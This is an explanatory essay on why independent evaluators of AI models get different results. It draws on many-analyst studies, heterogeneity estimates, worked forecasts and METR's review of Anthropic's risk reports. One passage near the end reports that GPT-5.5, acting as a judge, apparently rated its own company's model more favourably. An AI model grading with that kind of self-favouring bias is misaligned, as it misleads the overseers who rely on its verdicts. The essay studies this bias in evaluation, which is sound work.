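Organisations can also disagree when neither runs a new test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In one of these reports, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this. That is a judgement about the argument, so someone can agree with it and still think the risk is very low.

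Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating. Two organisations could therefore weigh such evidence the same way and still publish different ratings.

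Two organisations can also publish the same rating for different reasons, and the reasons affect whether the rating is likely to apply to the next model. A low risk rating may no longer hold for a more capable model if it was given because the current one can't do much damage, but it could still hold if it was given because the safeguards work. A developer that is sure of its rating also has less reason to look for evidence against it.

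METR's review of the February report is more like a second analysis of one dataset than a replication, since it assesses a case that Anthropic built. Anthropic also gave METR some unpublished material, so METR had evidence that readers of the public report did not. Any danger that Anthropic's tests failed to detect could be missing from both organisations' assessments. The two organisations also exchange views. After its first review, METR (2026) published an updated one covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make. Some later agreement may come from that exchange, as with the finance teams that revised their work after comments.

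## How much disagreement to expect between evaluators of one AI model

Two organisations that run the same test on the same AI model should usually get results within a few percentage points of each other if their software works. If each organisation chooses its own tasks, a gap of ten points or more would not be surprising. Both forecasts are rough because they rely mainly on studies of other subjects. The table lists those studies alongside the joint tests of AI models, but the spreads are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

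| Case | Fixed | Free | Spread | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football red cards (Silberzahn and colleagues) | Data, question | Reading of the question, covariates, model | Odds ratios of 0.89 to 2.93, standard deviation 0.45 | Dropping two odd estimates (0.18), a shared reading of the question (0.10) |
| Immigration and social policy, 73 teams | Data, hypothesis | Measures, model | 54 conclusions against the hypothesis, 23 for it, 12 undecided | Comparing effect sizes, nearly all close to zero |
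| Brain imaging, 70 teams | Scans, nine hypotheses | Processing, model, cut-off | Two teams gave opposite answers about 30% of the time | Comparing full maps instead of yes-or-no answers |
| Finance (Menkveld and colleagues) | Data, six questions | Measures, model | On average, similar to sampling error | Comments and the best papers (interquartile range down 47%) |
| US immigration policy (DACA), 146 teams | Policy, data source | Design, data cleaning, model | Interquartile range of 3.7 points | Cleaned data (2.7), but not a prescribed design |
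| Ecology, 174 teams | Data, question | Measures, subset of data, model | τ of 0.26 for blue tits and 0.1 for eucalyptus, without outliers | Dropping outliers, for eucalyptus only |
| One hundred published claims (Aczel and colleagues) | Data, claim | Analysis | Two analysts disagreed roughly 30% of the time | Experimental instead of observational data, somewhat |
| Many Labs and similar projects | Protocol, analysis | Participants, site | No detectable variation in 48 of 68 effects | Already narrow |
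| Competition and morality, 45 designs | Hypothesis, pool of participants | Study design | τ about twice the average effect | A standardised analysis, slightly |
| AI analysts (Gao and Xiao) | Data, six questions | Measures, model | Interquartile ranges of 0.4 to 10.7 points a year | Top reports, on three questions, largely through imitation |
| Steered AI analysts (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*) | Data, hypothesis, estimand | AI model, persona, analysis | Support for a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 points between personas | Rejecting flawed runs, partly |
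| Three institutes, one AI model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | AI model, benchmarks | Prompts, software | 1.6 points in maths, 9.4 in reading | Debugging, in maths |
| Institutes' agent test (Seah and colleagues) | Transcripts, grading guide | Human or AI grader | Disagreement on 23% to 28% of tasks | Nothing in this exercise |
| Singapore and South Korea | AI models, scenarios, criteria, judge model | Software | Five of six gaps under 5 points, one of 23 | Not tested |
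| Customer-service transcripts (Im) | Transcripts | Scoring method | Pass rates of 96% and 53% | Not the company policy, which did not help the main judge |

Laboratories that followed one protocol agreed most closely, even though each tested different people. Teams that shared a dataset still had to choose what to measure and how, and those choices often affected the results more than a new sample would have. The topics also differ between rows, so the table can't show how much of the difference in agreement comes from the protocol.

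Removing mistakes narrowed several spreads, but more expertise rarely did. The evidence on whether careful work narrowed them is mixed. In *Non-Standard Errors*, a 2021 working paper on the finance experiment, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues reported only a weak link between the spread and the work's reproducibility or peer ratings. Their final article reported a clearer link for both.

### Estimates for populations, designs and analyses

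Holzmeister and colleagues calculated the heterogeneity factor H, the multiplier for standard errors, for every suitable study they could find in the social sciences:

| Source of variation | Median H | Lowest and highest | Estimates | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 1.08 | 1.00 and 3.91 | 70 | 13 |
| Designs | 3.36 | 1.92 and 10.44 | 11 | 2 |
| Analyses | 4.08 | 1.72 and 12.69 | 5 | 3 |

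The contrast between populations and the other two sources is fairly certain, because even the lowest estimates for designs and analyses are well above the median for populations. The medians for designs and analyses are much less certain.

The highest estimate for analyses, 12.69, comes from the red-card study and depends on two of its 29 teams, which reported extremely small standard errors rather than the largest odds ratios. They are presumably Team 4 (an interval of 1.20 to 1.21) and Team 10 (1.01 to 1.05). The calculation gives precise estimates more weight, so these two made the typical standard error look tiny and H very large. Without them, H falls to 2.72. Holzmeister and colleagues note in an earlier working paper that the median for all five analytical estimates then also falls to 2.72.

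The choice of formula also affects H. A simpler version uses the ordinary standard deviation of the estimates and the average standard error. It gives a median of 3.23 for analyses, and 1.72 for the red-card study without the two teams.

The analytical estimates have other problems. Shared sampling error makes them too low, different readings of the question make them too high, and no one knows which bias is larger. Holzmeister and colleagues describe a cleaner experiment, in which organisers randomly split a dataset and give each analyst a separate part, but they found no study that had used this design.

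The estimates for populations may be too low because the samples were alike. They may also be slightly too high, because the calculation rounds negative estimates of τ² up to zero, and 19 of the 70 estimates showed no variation.

Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a conservative reading of their results would roughly double a study's standard error, though they think it is too early to recommend a particular multiplier. Two reviews of published meta-analyses in psychology, one covering more than 700 and the other 200, support a similar figure. Their median I² values were 71% and 74%, which correspond to an H of about 1.9. These figures combine every source of variation, but selective publication distorts them.

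### Which kind of disagreement applies to AI evaluation

In a test of an AI model, the tasks take the place of participants. The difference between two evaluators' results is sampling error if they draw tasks at random from the same pool, and design heterogeneity if they build different pools. For example, if one organisation tests hacking with easy puzzles and another uses hard ones, adding more puzzles of the same difficulty to each test will not make their results agree.

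Rerunning a fixed protocol is closest to a multi-site replication, so an H near 1 is a reasonable starting point. However, parts of the evaluation can still vary under a fixed protocol. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of tool-using agents in which a language model writes new grading criteria for every task on each run. Across 23 runs on the same 95 tasks, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Drawing 95 new tasks for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so these runs varied about as much as if the tasks had changed. The agent's behaviour, the criteria and the final verdicts could all differ between runs, and the standard deviation doesn't show how much each contributed.

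Evaluators can separate these sources by repeating one step at a time. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build complete web applications, did this for six applications. Each of three models built every application five times, and a judge model graded each version once. The judge then graded a single version of each application five times. For two of the models, the averages from rebuilding and regrading were within 2 points of each other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rebuilt versions averaged 19.4% and the regraded ones 37.6%, probably because the regraded ones happened to be unusually good. The standard error from regrading was only 1.0 point, so an evaluator who had only regraded would have reported a precise score nearly twice as high as the model's average.

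Evaluators who choose their own tasks are most like the research teams in the studies of design heterogeneity. The question "Is this model good at hacking?" leaves at least as many choices open as "Does competition affect moral behaviour?", because an evaluator has to decide which skills to include, how hard the tasks should be, which tools the model gets and what counts as success.

Interpreting shared transcripts most resembles a many-analyst study. The analytical estimates of H come from observational data, which usually leave analysts more choices than experiments do, so they may be too high for tests with a clear answer key, though perhaps not for transcripts of long, open-ended tasks. In Im's comparison, two ways of scoring the same episodes gave pass rates 43 percentage points apart.

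A narrow enough question can leave little room for interpretation. Im also tried a simple rule, with no AI judge, that checked whether a task called for a change to the company's database and whether the agent had made one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes that human labellers had confirmed, while the main AI judge passed at least 10 of them. But the rule only works if someone specifies in advance whether a change is appropriate, as the benchmark does. A company serving real customers may not know this. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent made the right change.

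Graders can also agree because they influence one another. In the institutes' agent test, Seah and colleagues let the human graders consult the judge models' verdicts. If the human graders relied on those verdicts, the 23% to 28% disagreement understates how often they would have differed if they had graded independently.

### A worked forecast

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements of any AI model. Suppose that a model passes 60% of 400 tasks. The standard error is

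√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.0245, or 2.45 percentage points.

A second evaluator tests the same model on 400 different tasks. If both results are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√2 × H × 2.45 points.

The table applies this to three values of H and assumes that the differences follow a bell curve.

| H | What it represents | Standard deviation of the difference | Half of gaps are larger than | One gap in 20 is larger than |
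|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sampling error only | 3.5 points | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| 1.08 | Median for populations | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 3.36 | Median for designs | 11.6 points | 7.9 points | 22.8 points |

A 10-point gap would therefore suggest a fault if both organisations had run the same protocol. If they had designed their tests separately, they should expect a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

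H depends on sample size, so evaluators can't carry it unchanged from one study to another. With 400 tasks and an H of 3.36, the standard deviation between evaluators (τ) is 7.9 points. If both evaluators instead use 1,600 tasks of the same kinds, the standard error halves to 1.22 points, but τ stays at 7.9. The standard deviation of the difference falls only from 11.6 to 11.2 points, while H rises to 6.5. With 100 tasks each, the standard deviation of the difference would be 13.1 points and H only 1.9. Holzmeister and colleagues also say in their working paper that a researcher whose standard error differs from the average should recalculate H.

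Applying the studies' τ to pass rates instead gives a larger forecast. The median τ was 0.06 for populations and 0.23 for designs, in standard deviations of the outcome. With a pass rate of 60%, the results of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 49 points, so these τ values equal about 3 and 11 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two evaluators is then 5.4 points for a shared protocol and 16.3 for separate designs, up from 3.7 and 11.6. This conversion is rough, because the original studies measured differences between groups and a pass rate is a single level. Neither method is clearly right, so for separate designs the range from 11.6 to 16.3 points is a better guide than either figure.

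Both methods also assume that scores have room to vary. On a test where a model passes 97% of tasks, two evaluators' scores can't differ by 20 points unless one evaluation has gone badly wrong. Disagreement about the same model can therefore look small on an easy test and large on one of medium difficulty.

### What published scores suggest

Public benchmark results offer a partial check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. If each case involved two organisations and the differences followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 7.8% of the scale.

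Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure. Of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% had a gap above the threshold, which by the same arithmetic implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 7.2% may be too low, because some of these pairs may have had no scores on the same measure to compare. The higher figure may be too high, because some of the 181 cases may have involved more than two organisations and the largest gap grows with the number of reports. The two figures span much of the range between the forecasts for shared protocols and for separate designs.

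The 5% threshold does not allow for sampling error. In the worked example, two evaluators with separate sets of 400 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about 15% of the time even if they worked identically. But organisations that report results on the same public benchmark usually use the same tasks, so chance should explain less of the gap in these data.

Readers can rarely find out what does explain the disagreement. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results were reported without at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one reporter. The few pairs that several organisations chose to report may not be typical.

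### When evaluators share the tasks

If two evaluators use the same tasks, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and this part of the sampling error cancels when they compare results. The standard deviation of the difference is then

√(2 × (τ² + (1 − ρ) × σ²)),

where σ is each evaluator's standard error and ρ is the correlation between their sampling errors. The value of ρ depends on how consistently the model performs. If it always passes some tasks and always fails the others, ρ is 1 and the sampling error cancels completely. If it has the same 60% chance on every task, ρ is 0 and sharing the tasks doesn't help.

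If ρ is 0.8, sharing tasks reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 3.5 points to 1.5 when there is no variation between evaluators. With the small τ implied by an H of 1.08, it reduces it from 3.7 to 2.1. But if the evaluators differ with a τ of 7.9 points for some other reason, such as how they grade, the reduction is only from 11.6 to 11.2. Sharing tasks therefore makes a faulty set-up much easier to detect when the protocol is otherwise the same, but helps little when evaluators grade very differently.

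It also doesn't bring either evaluator closer to the model's pass rate on tasks in general. Both could report 65% because the 400 tasks happened to be easy, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal this. Shared software has the same drawback. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the institutes ran their first joint test on two separate platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They wanted to make the tools work better together, but using two platforms can also reveal a fault that exists in only one of them.

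### How little a few evaluators reveal

Two or three evaluators can show that a result depends on who ran the test, but they can't show by how much results generally vary. If results follow a bell curve, statisticians can calculate a 95% interval for the true standard deviation from the one they observe:

| Number of evaluators | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
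| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 |

For example, the three institutes' scores on the reading benchmark had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the institutes were a random sample of competent evaluators, the true standard deviation among such evaluators could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points. Three close results are just as uninformative. If the true standard deviation were 8 points, three evaluators' scores would still have a standard deviation of 2 points or less about 6% of the time.

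These intervals are also too narrow. The observed standard deviation includes sampling error, and subtracting it to estimate τ adds uncertainty. Real results often include a few extreme values, too. The red-card study had 29 teams, nearly enough for the narrowest interval in the table, yet dropping two of them cut the standard deviation by more than half. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the possible variation their five analysts per claim captured.

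Testing more models with the same evaluators helps only partly. If three organisations each tested ten models and their disagreements were unrelated from one model to the next, the interval would shrink to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the observed value. But an organisation with a lenient grader will probably be lenient with every model. Testing ten models would then give a good estimate of how far these three organisations differ, but little information about what a fourth would find.

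A single organisation can also look for variation by itself, with a multiverse analysis of its test. Gao and Xiao had AI agents do this for ten published papers, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The direction of the published effect usually held up, but statistical significance often did not. Five of the ten papers explicitly described a result as robust when the replication data did not support that claim. An AI developer's statement that its results are robust deserves similar caution unless the developer also publishes the alternatives it tried.

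### Evaluators with a stake

Most of the analysts in these studies were volunteers with little to gain from a particular answer. In the red-card study, 77 researchers expressed interest and 29 teams finished, so the participants probably enjoyed this kind of problem and had time for it. Evaluators of AI models often have more to gain, since a developer may want to release its model and an outside organisation may attract more attention or funding if it finds something alarming.

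Interests like these create consistent gaps between organisations' results, which H doesn't describe. H treats evaluators as random draws from one group, so averaging more of their results brings the estimate closer to the group's average. If most published results come from developers with similar interests, averaging them preserves the shared bias, and their close agreement makes the bias harder to notice.

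There is little direct evidence on how large such gaps are. Afrasyab found that GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated its own company's model about 11 points more favourably than its general leniency would predict, but the interval for this effect includes zero. Each company also supplied only one model, so GPT-5.5 may have favoured a familiar writing style rather than its company's products. Miao and colleagues got opposing conclusions from AI agents with opposing beliefs, which suggests that a motive can matter a lot when analysts are free to try different analyses. However, an instruction to a language model is a poor substitute for the pressures on a company.

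Evaluators can limit the search by publishing their plans in advance. This should reduce bias but not necessarily disagreement. Aczel and colleagues expect registering an analysis to do little to make researchers' results more similar, because each researcher could register a different defensible method and follow it.

Developers also document their tests less fully than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These omissions make a suspicious gap between the two scores hard to investigate, but they are not evidence that the developers' scores are wrong.

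### A system that can be rerun

In other ways, AI evaluators should find it easier to agree than social scientists do. An evaluator can restart a model from the same point thousands of times, while a social scientist can't rerun 2012 to see how a policy would have affected different people. Two organisations with different scores can also exchange code, run each other's tasks and change one setting at a time until they find the cause, as the institutes did with Singapore's first maths score.

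The social-science estimates of H describe disagreement before any such investigation, so they are a reasonable forecast for reports that organisations publish separately. They are probably too high for organisations that compare transcripts and correct mistakes before publishing. Correcting them requires access to the same version of the model, which an outside evaluator may not have if the developer updates or withdraws it, and it won't remove differences that come from asking different questions.

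### Unequal effort

The analogy is weakest when evaluators want to know the most that an AI model can do. The model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the evaluator used a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Most of these evaluator's mistakes lower the score, so differences in effort pull results below the AI model's true limit, whereas the random-effects model assumes that results scatter evenly around it.

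Suppose five evaluators test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and report success rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%. The average is 34%. If the evaluator who reported 60% worked harder on the prompts and scored the results correctly, the average understates what a determined user could achieve, because the other four results reflect less effort. The lower scores might be more relevant to everyday use, though, because most people won't spend weeks refining their prompts.

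Taking the highest score favours lucky runs and lenient grading. In the example with 400 tasks and a standard error of 2.45 points, the highest of five equally good evaluations would on average be about 2.8 points too high by chance alone. A gap of 25 points is far too large to be explained by chance, so the other evaluators would need to inspect the transcripts and try the same prompts before deciding whether they had missed an ability or the fifth evaluator had made a mistake.
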